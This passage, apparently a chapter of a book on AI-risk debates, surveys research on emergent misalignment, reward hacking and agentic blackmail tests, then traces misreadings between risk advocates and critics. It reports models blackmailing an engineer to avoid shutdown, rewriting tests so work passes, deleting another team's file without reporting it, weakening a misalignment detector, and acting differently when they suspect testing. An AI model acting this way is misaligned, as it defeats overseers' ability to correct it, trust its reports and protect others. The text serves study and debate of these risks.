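Small changes in training can have large and unexpected effects on an imitation of this kind. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

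The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o judged how harmful the answers were. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some answers the model praised Nazi ideology, gave users violent advice, or said that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and his collaborators, who first released the result in February 2025, called it emergent misalignment.

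Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with the requests changed so that the user asked for a security hole, for example to use in teaching. Neither produced similar behavior, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. They suggested that the effect depends on the intention the assistant seems to have. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program usually means harm, and the model seems to have learned to play that sort of character.

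Other narrow training had similar effects. Researchers got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Betley's group told a model to be evil and had it produce lists of numbers, which often included 666 and 911. They then trained a model on the lists without the instruction, and it still gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the training examples.

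Researchers have located something like this character inside the network. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, one group measured the average difference between the internal activity of a misaligned model and that of an ordinary one. Adding this difference to the ordinary model caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. Another group found that training on insecure code strengthened a feature they named a "toxic persona".

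This finding counts against the argument by Pinker, Baumeister, Pagel and LeCun that machines would lack a desire to dominate because they did not evolve. GPT-4o did not evolve, but it learned from a species that did. Omohundro's and Russell's robots would have sought power because it helped them complete their tasks, but GPT-4o wasn't reasoning that power would help it write bad code, and it had no task that ruling humans could advance. Pinker was right that domination is not part of intelligence, but a network that learns to predict human writing also learns about tyrants, and further training can lead it to behave like one. Muehlhauser and Pinker had both dismissed the megalomaniac AI as anthropomorphism, but there are now some grounds for expecting one from a network trained on human writing.

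A model that talks about ruling the world is not necessarily trying to rule it. Betley's group described the behavior as spread over many subjects and "non-goal-directed", and warned that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Four out of five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. A model with power as its goal would pursue it more consistently and would probably not announce it.

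The experiments also fit the orthogonality thesis. A short course of training changed the model's apparent values a great deal, but it could still hold a coherent conversation. The change was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a more capable successor to GPT-4o. If intelligence brought good values by itself, we would expect the opposite trend in these experiments.

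These findings fit much less well with the idea, familiar from counting arguments, that a machine's goals are like a random draw. If each of a model's values were drawn separately, we wouldn't expect training on insecure code to make it praise Nazis. The two go together because, in human writing, the same kind of person might do both. If decent traits also come in bundles, developers may not have to specify each one separately. But training a model on one bad behavior can also make it behave badly in many other ways.

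LeCun expected engineers to notice bad effects and correct them, but sometimes there may be nothing in the data for them to notice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with an unpleasant association, such as 666, 911 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). A model trained on the remaining sequences, which looked like ordinary numbers, could still become misaligned.

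### Stories about dangerous machines

Models may imitate characters in their training text, and the characters most like them are fictional AIs, many of which turn on their makers. This possibility became important after tests in which models seemed at first to behave like Omohundro's chess robot. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left no ethical way to reach the goal, and that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them.

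A year later, Anthropic blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave the evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all the examples Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be safe were conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model worked alone with software tools. The researchers think the model had too little training for this situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

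One of their results fits this explanation better than Omohundro's. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A machine that calculates that it can't finish its task while switched off should reach the same answer under any name, but a model that has learned to play a well-behaved character called Claude could plausibly behave worse under a different one.

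The models may still have been reasoning about means and ends. They turned to harmful plans mainly when nothing else would reach the goal, so their behavior depended on what would work. A model can also play a character who reasons in this way. If a computer in a novel discovers that its crew plans to disconnect it, a good continuation will show the computer planning intelligently. A model that acted out such a plan while controlling real equipment would cause real harm.

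Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what models expect of AIs. They had a model write stories in which AIs behave well and blackmail is never mentioned. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on thousands of examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations in which an assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

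According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This result is less impressive for the earliest of these models, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic also admits that its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

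Anthropic was explaining its own product's behavior after the fact. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of whether writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch on about 550 billion words and pieces of words. The first version had ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI or sinister nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, about 9 percent of the text. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and well for the other.

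They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad options included gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, inspired by the forecast "AI 2027", an AI designing its successor has to choose between its developers' goals and its own. The invented documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
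|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AIs clearly helped, including on questions they did not cover. Adding millions of documents about bad AIs made a small difference to one set of questions and none to the other. The third row therefore gives little support to critics who complain that advocates frighten people with stories, and who could take the second row as evidence that the stories also harm the machines. A model that couldn't tell the two options apart would score about 50 percent, so even the scores of 45 and 51 are weak evidence of bad character. The advocates' writings may even be useful, since many of the good stories show an AI considering the dangerous option and rejecting it.

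The effects partly survived further training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version with ordinary text. Oddly, the version with bad stories now also did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that behavior a network has learned to represent clearly may be easier to train away. Their models were much weaker than current ones, and picking an option from a list is very different from carrying out a plan. The experiment shows that human writing influences these choices, but not how much of that influence remains after months of training to complete difficult tasks.

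### Learning to cheat

Training on tasks can produce bad behavior that has little to do with stories people have written. Suppose a model is learning to repair programs. In 90 of 100 attempts it tries honestly, and 30 percent of those pass the automatic check. In the other 10 it rewrites the check so that anything passes. That gives 27 honest successes and 10 cheats, so cheats make up 27 percent of the successes. If each round of training makes the model behave as it did when it succeeded, the share of cheating rises from 10 percent to 27, then to 55, then to 80. This can happen without the model wanting a high score, because training strengthens whatever behavior passed the check.

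Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common. The British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the average share of runs in which a model cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

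These are all capable models, and three of the four come from the same company, so ability does not determine how a model will behave. This is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis, but it is an easy test for the thesis to pass. A model that cheats and one that doesn't may both be trying to finish the task, and differ only in what they will do to achieve that. Bostrom's claim was about final goals, including goals far stranger than these. The lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might suggest that cleverer models are more honest, but their developers may also have trained harder against cheating.

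The rates are also less stable than they look in a table of models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they moved to a new problem with no record of anyone's work, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheating. Cheating spread even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, with 34 percent of agents cheating in that case.

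Vaid's agents picked up bad behavior from one another, unlike Bostrom's pi machine, which keeps its single goal whatever the agents around it do. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that training produces a collection of habits, and it weakens predictions that depend on a model protecting a fixed final goal. It isn't very reassuring, because habits that spread between agents could lead a whole group to go wrong together.

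Learning to cheat can also make a model behave worse in other ways, as training on insecure code did. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study of a model that had learned to cheat on its tests. When researchers asked it to build a tool for detecting misalignment, it produced a weakened one. Further training with human ratings made it behave well in conversation, but not when programming. The researchers then tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. This resembles Betley's version in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching, so writing it no longer suggested bad character.

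### Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Christiano

People who take the danger seriously disagree about which of these processes matters most. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He considered the argument that a model trained on many kinds of task will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and then seek it everywhere. He thought that people who call this inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his view, they assume a machine with one narrow goal, whereas real models take on a wide range of motives and personas from human writing.

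Amodei still worries about what those personas might be. A model could copy the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes his remedy, which is to train models on a particular identity and a "central document of values". He agrees with Cegłowski that complex minds have complex motives, and with Pinker that real machines have more than one goal, but he doesn't share either man's conclusion. The experiments on insecure code and on stories about AI support his account well. His company also has a commercial interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on the internet and points to a remedy the company can apply.

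Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to develop less human goals. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, and they compare training with natural selection. Natural selection favored ancestors who found enough energy to survive and have children, and it produced people who enjoy ice cream but also sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. It would have been hard to predict this by watching those ancestors. They think a model rewarded for helping people will similarly come to want things that went along with reward in training, and that with more power it will pursue versions of those things that have little to do with people.

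Humanlike conversation doesn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress, who can play a drunk without drinking. Emergent misalignment supports their claim that nobody can foresee what training will do, since Betley's group admitted that the effect surprised researchers in the field. But once people had seen the effect, they could explain it in human terms. Most of the bad behavior found so far consists of familiar vices such as lying, cheating, blackmail and boasting, not strange preferences like a taste for sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that strange preferences will show only in machines strong enough to act on them. If so, experiments on today's models can't do much to confirm or refute the prediction.

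Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, focused mainly on the ratings themselves. In *Sock puppets*, Shivaune Field (2026) reported his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

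OpenAI calls one version of this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. It might seek approval so that nobody modifies it before it can pursue something else, which is Bostrom's treacherous turn. Or it might value approval for its own sake, which could also end badly, because a powerful model that wanted only good grades would have a reason to take control of the grading. Neither motive requires the model to be like a villain from a novel or to have a preference as odd as a taste for sucralose. Both require it to plan about the grader, whereas cheating can increase in a program-repair task without such planning.

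Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported that Christiano said in another of the lectures that models can recognize when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. If he is right, low rates of blackmail and cheating are harder to interpret. Gray Swan will give the same score to a model that leaves the check alone because it is trying to repair the program and one that leaves it alone because it expects somebody to look. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

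## The recurring misreadings and where they came from

In each of the seven disputes, someone answered a claim the other side had not made. Different people kept making the same few mistakes.

| What one side said | What the other side heard | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Power would help a machine reach many different goals | Machines will want power for its own sake | Pinker, Baumeister, Pagel, and LeCun and Zador on the case for risk |
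| A machine could kill people as a side effect of its task | A machine will kill people out of malice | Searle on Bostrom |
| A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal | A very intelligent machine will probably have a terrible goal | Goertzel on Bostrom in 2015; Cegłowski on the paper clip machine |
| A machine may know what we meant and not care | A machine may fail to understand what we meant | Loosemore, Brooks and Pinker on paper clips and dopamine drips |
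| A machine could be far more intelligent than people | Intelligence can grow without limit | Kelly on advocates in general |
| Superintelligence is more than 25 years away | Superintelligence is no threat | Etzioni on the fellows he polled |
| A machine with such a goal is unlikely | A machine with such a goal is impossible | Muehlhauser on Goertzel; Gray on Cegłowski |
| A tool would only report what it had calculated | A boxed agent that answers questions would be safe | Yudkowsky on Karnofsky |
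| Engineers will build in safeguards | I don't see why a machine would resist being switched off | Muehlhauser and Russell on LeCun |
| The argument for risk is mistaken | I would rather not think about the risk | Russell on AI researchers in 2019 |
| Advanced AI could be dangerous | AI is bad, and its benefits don't count | Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg, as Russell quoted them |

Some of the critics' mistakes made a weak remedy look sufficient. Anyone who thinks machines would seek power out of ambition will expect them to be safe if ambition is left out, but a machine built to compute digits of pi might still take over a power station to compute more of them. Anyone who thinks a machine would drug people because it misunderstood them will want to teach it more about people, though a machine that understands and doesn't care would use the lessons to predict what they will do next. And a critic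 who reads the orthogonality thesis as a forecast can dismiss it by saying that nobody wants to build a paper clip maximizer, even though the thesis doesn't rule out engineers building one by mistake.

Because the advocates misread the critics, their replies didn't address the critics' objections. When Goertzel doubted that a realistic project would ever produce a Mickey Mouse machine, Muehlhauser asked what the machine would do if it existed. When LeCun said that competent designers would include safeguards, advocates replied by explaining again why a machine without safeguards would resist. The advocates were largely right about such machines, but this gave the critics no reason to change their minds.

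In 2019 Russell also wrote that "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial", and he suspected that "tribalism" was the main reason a Stanford report had called superhuman robots probably impossible. Some of the arguments he criticized are weak, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. But he concluded that skeptics had failed to explain why superintelligent AI would "necessarily" stay under human control, when Pinker and LeCun had argued only that people could probably keep it there. He answered Pinker's point about the safety culture of modern societies, but he quoted a remark of LeCun's about emotions and left out LeCun's comparison with a car that has no brakes.

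Critics diagnosed advocates too. In the same article, Russell objected to Etzioni's suggestion that people fear AI as weavers once feared mechanical looms, because they don't know what it will do to them. Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that in 2017 Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, called Elon Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI safety researcher, has examples from both sides. It describes AI researchers dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and Russell as a specialist in old-fashioned methods. The memoirist then says that none of the critiques of the book were very good, and that taking the danger seriously would have spoiled the celebration for the people who pioneered deep learning. That may be true, but researchers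 with that motive could also have had a good reason to reject the argument.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Each side accused the other of imagining machines as people. Bostrom opened his 2012 paper with a section called "Avoiding anthropomorphism", two years before Pinker complained about people projecting alpha-male psychology onto AI. Bostrom borrowed an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had presumably given the monster human desires without considering whether a giant insect would have them. Bostrom thought an AI's motives could be much stranger than an alien's, since the alien would have evolved to care about food, injury and offspring.

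Pinker could have used the same example, because a robot that longs to rule the Earth is as badly imagined as an insect that longs for the woman. His charge was fair against the films and against some people who took the danger seriously. James Miller said that an AI's "fear of death" would lead it to kill us, and the computer scientist Daniel Hillis wrote that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power", in one of the essays excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. But Hillis also pointed out that people design corporations and governments to serve them, and that these develop goals their designers did not intend. The charge was unfair against Omohundro and Bostrom, who described machines that would protect themselves without any human motive.

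Advocates had a fair complaint against critics who assumed that a machine could only come to protect itself the way people did. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that threatening a machine with execution would have no meaningful effect unless someone had deliberately programmed it to preserve itself. The AI researcher Roger Schank saw no reason to worry about robot servants forming a union, because computers don't have human needs. Both were right to deny machines human feelings, but they took for granted that machines without those feelings would not behave in the ways the feelings make people behave.

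Other contributors imagined machines as unusually good people. Dirk Helbing expected intelligent machines to learn that it is good to cooperate and consider others. His reason was that cooperation works, but it works only while a machine needs partners.

The charge of anthropomorphism was also unfair to Loosemore, who claimed only that the nanny AI was inconsistent by its own standards. It doesn't fit Goertzel well either. He expected his machine to turn out somewhat human because he planned to give it a roughly human design and a human upbringing. Anthropomorphism is a mistake only when there are no grounds for the comparison, and developers have since provided some grounds by training models on human writing.

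### Who had read what

Goertzel and Karnofsky both knew the institute's writings well, and the gaps they found in its argument were real.

The Edge contributors are harder to judge. MIRI collected excerpts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, choosing passages about what machines would want and what would follow from it. In these excerpts, only Omohundro explains why most systems would achieve their goals better by gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Russell refers to the explanation, and Thomas Dietterich comes near it when he considers the worry that a "devious" system might talk people into giving it more resources. He answers that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day. An author can know an argument and choose to leave it out, so its absence is weak evidence that the author didn't know it. But the only reason several contributors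 gave for not worrying was that machines lack human needs, and someone who knew the argument would probably have seen that this doesn't answer it.

Nor did reading protect people from mistakes. Goertzel still misread Omohundro, and Pinker was still misstating the argument about self-preservation in 2020.

The weaker objections were also widely influential. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky went on to run, described the arguments in Edge's "The Myth of AI" as "broadly representative" of those it had seen against taking the risk seriously. Karnofsky's own 2012 objection was different and better.

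### The word "drive"

Seth Baum, director of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, remarked in its *October Newsletter* that researchers had examined the debates over global warming in great detail, while debates about AI "have barely been studied at all". Any account of where the misreadings came from therefore relies on a few counts of news coverage and on what the participants wrote. The participants themselves named the word "drive" as one cause.

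Omohundro had defined his drives as tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but criticized the word "drive" in a footnote. He thought it suggested that a machine would feel an urge, like one that a person can sometimes resist through willpower. His counterexample was filing a tax return, which helps people with many of their other goals by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say that anyone has a drive to do it.

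People kept using the word "drive" after he objected to it. In 2015 Omohundro called the same tendencies "rational drives" and explained that they were subgoals. In his Reddit answers that October, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Stephen Hawking agreed with a biologist that we should not expect AI to have the goals of evolved creatures. Two sentences later, citing Omohundro, he said it would probably develop "a drive to survive" as a step toward whatever goal it had. Russell's wording in 2019 was worse. LeCun had said that machines would not have destructive "emotions" unless people built them in, and Russell replied that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway, as subgoals". He meant that it would act to preserve itself, but a reader could easily conclude that he and LeCun disagreed about feelings.

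It is hard to say how much harm the word did. In 2016 Omohundro recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, and screamed that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that he was anthropomorphizing, that his argument applied only to evolved systems, or that his view of intelligence was insufficiently "feminine". He had expected them to say "Oh my goodness" and start working out how to design safe systems.

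This is an advocate's memory of his opponents, though Pinker and LeCun made some of the same objections in print. By 2016 Omohundro could explain the chess robot in one sentence without using the word. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it, yet very smart people kept arguing against it. Some of them may have had a point. The person who shouted about economics was rejecting Omohundro's premise that a machine would plan as rational choice theory describes, and Bostrom also had doubts about part of it.

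### Headlines and famous names

In 2014 the argument reached a large public, often in connection with a film. In April the publisher Taylor & Francis announced a new paper by Omohundro in a press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014). The publisher warned that a chess computer "could be a very sore loser", compared the danger to the plot of *The Terminator*, and likened the machine to a human or animal trying to survive. The passages quoted from Omohundro's paper are also alarming, since he warns that most simple goals will cause harmful behavior. But he says only that a robot can't play or win games once it is unplugged, not that it has feelings about losing. On May 1 Hawking, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth scientist published a warning in The Independent. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the release of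 the film *Transcendence* inspired it. In August Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

These warnings changed what people associated with AI. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, examined Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly connected AI with existential risk. This association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and they attributed it to experts speaking out in public rather than to any actual disaster. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied the warnings of 2014 to 2018 and was less willing to call the speakers experts, since their undoubted expertise was in other fields. Russell's expertise was in AI, but reporters preferred bigger names. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, complained that the media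 focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Viktoriya Krakovna and Tegmark helped to found, published a mild open letter about making AI robust and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that CNET and BBC News had turned it into a warning of doom without quoting anyone who had helped to write it. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria. The magazine's writer accused other journalists of lying, but overcorrected by presenting runaway AI as a question that the institute wanted a few people to explore without much urgency. After Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research, the writer had to add a note admitting to having underplayed the institute's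 interest in acting on superintelligence.

Many computer scientists believe that press coverage of AI is relentlessly negative. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes one of them, Zachary Lipton, calling it "sensationalised crap", and confirms that some articles carry stills from the *Terminator* films.

For the fullest count from the period, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published since 1986. Three paid workers rated each of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, but there were only 231 such mentions in thirty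 years, even though a paragraph counted if a single worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples of losing control, so their count can't separate articles about robot uprisings from articles about Omohundro's argument. It also covers only one, rather sober newspaper.

Reporters who knew the subject still used the films as shorthand. Metz summed up Musk's fears as the idea that machines smarter than people "could turn against us", and referred readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001*. Further down, he described a program that OpenAI had trained to win points in a boat-racing game, which it did by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. This example is much closer to what advocates feared, but it doesn't fit a headline about killer robots. Careful writing didn't prevent misleading imagery either. Russell's 2019 article,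 in which he denies that a machine would have to want to stay alive, appeared under a photograph of a robot hand holding a human skull.

Coverage of this kind probably shaped what critics thought they were answering. Lanier's talk on Edge began with reports about Musk and Hawking, and Edge's editors quoted Hawking in their 2015 question. This helps explain why Pinker wrote about despots in 2014, but it explains less of what he wrote in 2018, when he knew the examples about paper clips and dopamine drips.

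### Short comments and scattered arguments

In their 2015 question, Edge's editors also invited people to think of machines as persons. They asked whether AIs would have feelings or expect civil rights, and what kind of government AIs would choose. Nearly 200 people answered, and their replies became a 541-page book, with an average of fewer than three pages each.

Five hundred words is enough space for the advocates' argument. Russell fitted it into a comment on "The Myth of AI" that researchers later used in surveys. A critic with 500 words has a harder job, because a good reply has to set out the opponent's argument before answering it. Most contributors gave their own view without doing so. Tweets allowed even less space, and Musk's reply to Zuckerberg gave no argument.

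Before Bostrom's book came out in 2014, critics also had trouble finding the argument they were supposed to answer. Goertzel had to assemble it from conversations and web pages. Loosemore worked from a magazine column, an FAQ and a book chapter, which did not all describe the same machine. Critics had less excuse after the book appeared, but Searle reviewed it and still overlooked what Bostrom had written about consciousness.

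### Habits of thought

People trained in different fields asked different questions about AI. Evolutionary psychologists and biologists ask what a trait is for and what selected it. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, reasoned this way on Edge, writing that the human desire for power comes from primate evolution and not from intelligence. The biologist who wrote to Hawking argued that species compete because selection has favored those that reproduce, and that nothing similar need be true of AI. Both are right about where the human trait came from, but someone who looks only for a history of selection will miss behavior that a machine develops on its own because it helps with a task.

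Roboticists tend to ask what anyone has built. In his Edge essay, Brooks discussed a program that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. He wrote that people assume the program understands babies and toys as a person would, when it has only performed well at labeling. He compared fears of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives are around the corner. This habit protects against hype, but it also makes a hypothetical machine look like fiction. When the writer Sam Harris warned at a conference in 2018 that a race to build AI might leave too little time to make it safe, Brooks answered, "This is something you have made up."

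Decision theorists start by writing down a goal and then work out what follows. Russell wrote that for engineers who build machines to pursue a fixed objective, the orthogonality thesis "is just a given". To someone with this training, a critic who denies the conclusion seems to have made a logical error, which may be why Omohundro mentioned his nephew and Russell called LeCun's view mathematically false. But critics were often denying that anyone would write down such a goal, or that a real machine would plan so single-mindedly.

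Past disappointments mattered too. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes researchers in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, as wary because of earlier "AI winters", when funding dried up. Selman told Popular Science that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood the difficulty of scaling up better than newcomers did. Researchers who had seen ambitious promises about AI fail had reason to distrust warnings that assumed the same progress.

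None of these habits determined anyone's conclusion. LeCun, an engineer, argued from evolution, and Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution but reach the opposite conclusion.

### Attempts at correction

Advocates began correcting the public version almost as soon as it appeared. In December 2014 Muehlhauser explained on the World Economic Forum's website that AI probably wouldn't "wake up" and turn malicious, and that the danger was a machine using all available resources for its goals. He also conceded, as few in this literature do, that these points alone don't establish a serious threat to humanity, because the technical problems may be easier than they look, or countries may cooperate as they did to protect the ozone layer.

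Hawking's correction was more famous. A teacher told him on Reddit that every class on AI ended in "The Terminator Conversation", and asked how to represent his views. Hawking answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He said that people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood, and that humanity should avoid ending up in the ants' position. The Independent quoted his answer accurately, but under a headline that began "Stephen Hawking: Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity".

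The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* uses the same line and ant example. Its writer blames "boring pseudo-controversies" on people talking past each other, and suggests that people who know each other's views only from media quotes will overestimate how much they disagree. For example, someone who has heard only that the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars may think Ng doesn't care about safety, when he does. The writer also sympathizes with Brooks over tabloid images of metal monsters with shiny red eyes.

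The page deals well with malice, consciousness and robot bodies. To show that machines can have goals without feelings, it gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behavior we can most easily explain as an attempt to hit its target. But it omits the critics' best objections. Karnofsky had asked whether a capable machine must have goals, and Pinker and LeCun had asked why engineers would leave out safeguards. Neither question appears among the myths or the "interesting controversies" listed at the end.

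Critics published corrections of their own. ITIF (2016), a technology policy think tank, listed the claim that AI is going to kill us as a myth and warned that such myths could hold back the technology. The advocates' corrections did not reach everyone, either. In February 2017, the writer Michael Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) repeated Pinker's remarks on Edge about alpha males and "female lines", more than two years after Muehlhauser and Russell had answered the charge. That October, Émile Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017) called a similar article by Shermer "a jumble of misconstrued ideas".

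Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, offered an explanation for this persistence. In some early experiments, people heard a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked about it, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Baum concluded that preventing a false belief is better than correcting it. He suggested teaching prominent people about the subject before they comment on it, and damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, which has the same title, adds that the idea of a machine that outdoes people at everything can threaten their self-worth, which gives them a reason to doubt the idea whatever the evidence.

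In a companion paper the same year, Baum asked whether companies or researchers might spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect their funding, as tobacco companies did about cancer. He found nothing on that scale, only hints, such as AI academics playing down hype to protect their field. Most of the skepticism seemed to him to be honest intellectual debate.

Baum's clearest example of misinformation was Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university. But Baum also counted as misinformation any claim that later turns out to be false, so one side of every open question would qualify. For example, Bostrom thought an AI could learn to deceive its testers before they noticed that it was unsafe. Goertzel expected the AI to reveal that it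 was unsafe before it learned to deceive them, in what Baum calls a "sordid stumble". In 2018 nobody knew who was right, so a campaign against misinformation could have punished whichever of them was correct. Baum acknowledged this problem and said that unsettled claims need research and more careful handling. Claims about what an opponent wrote, such as Loosemore's misquotation of Omohundro, are much easier to settle because anyone can check the original passage.
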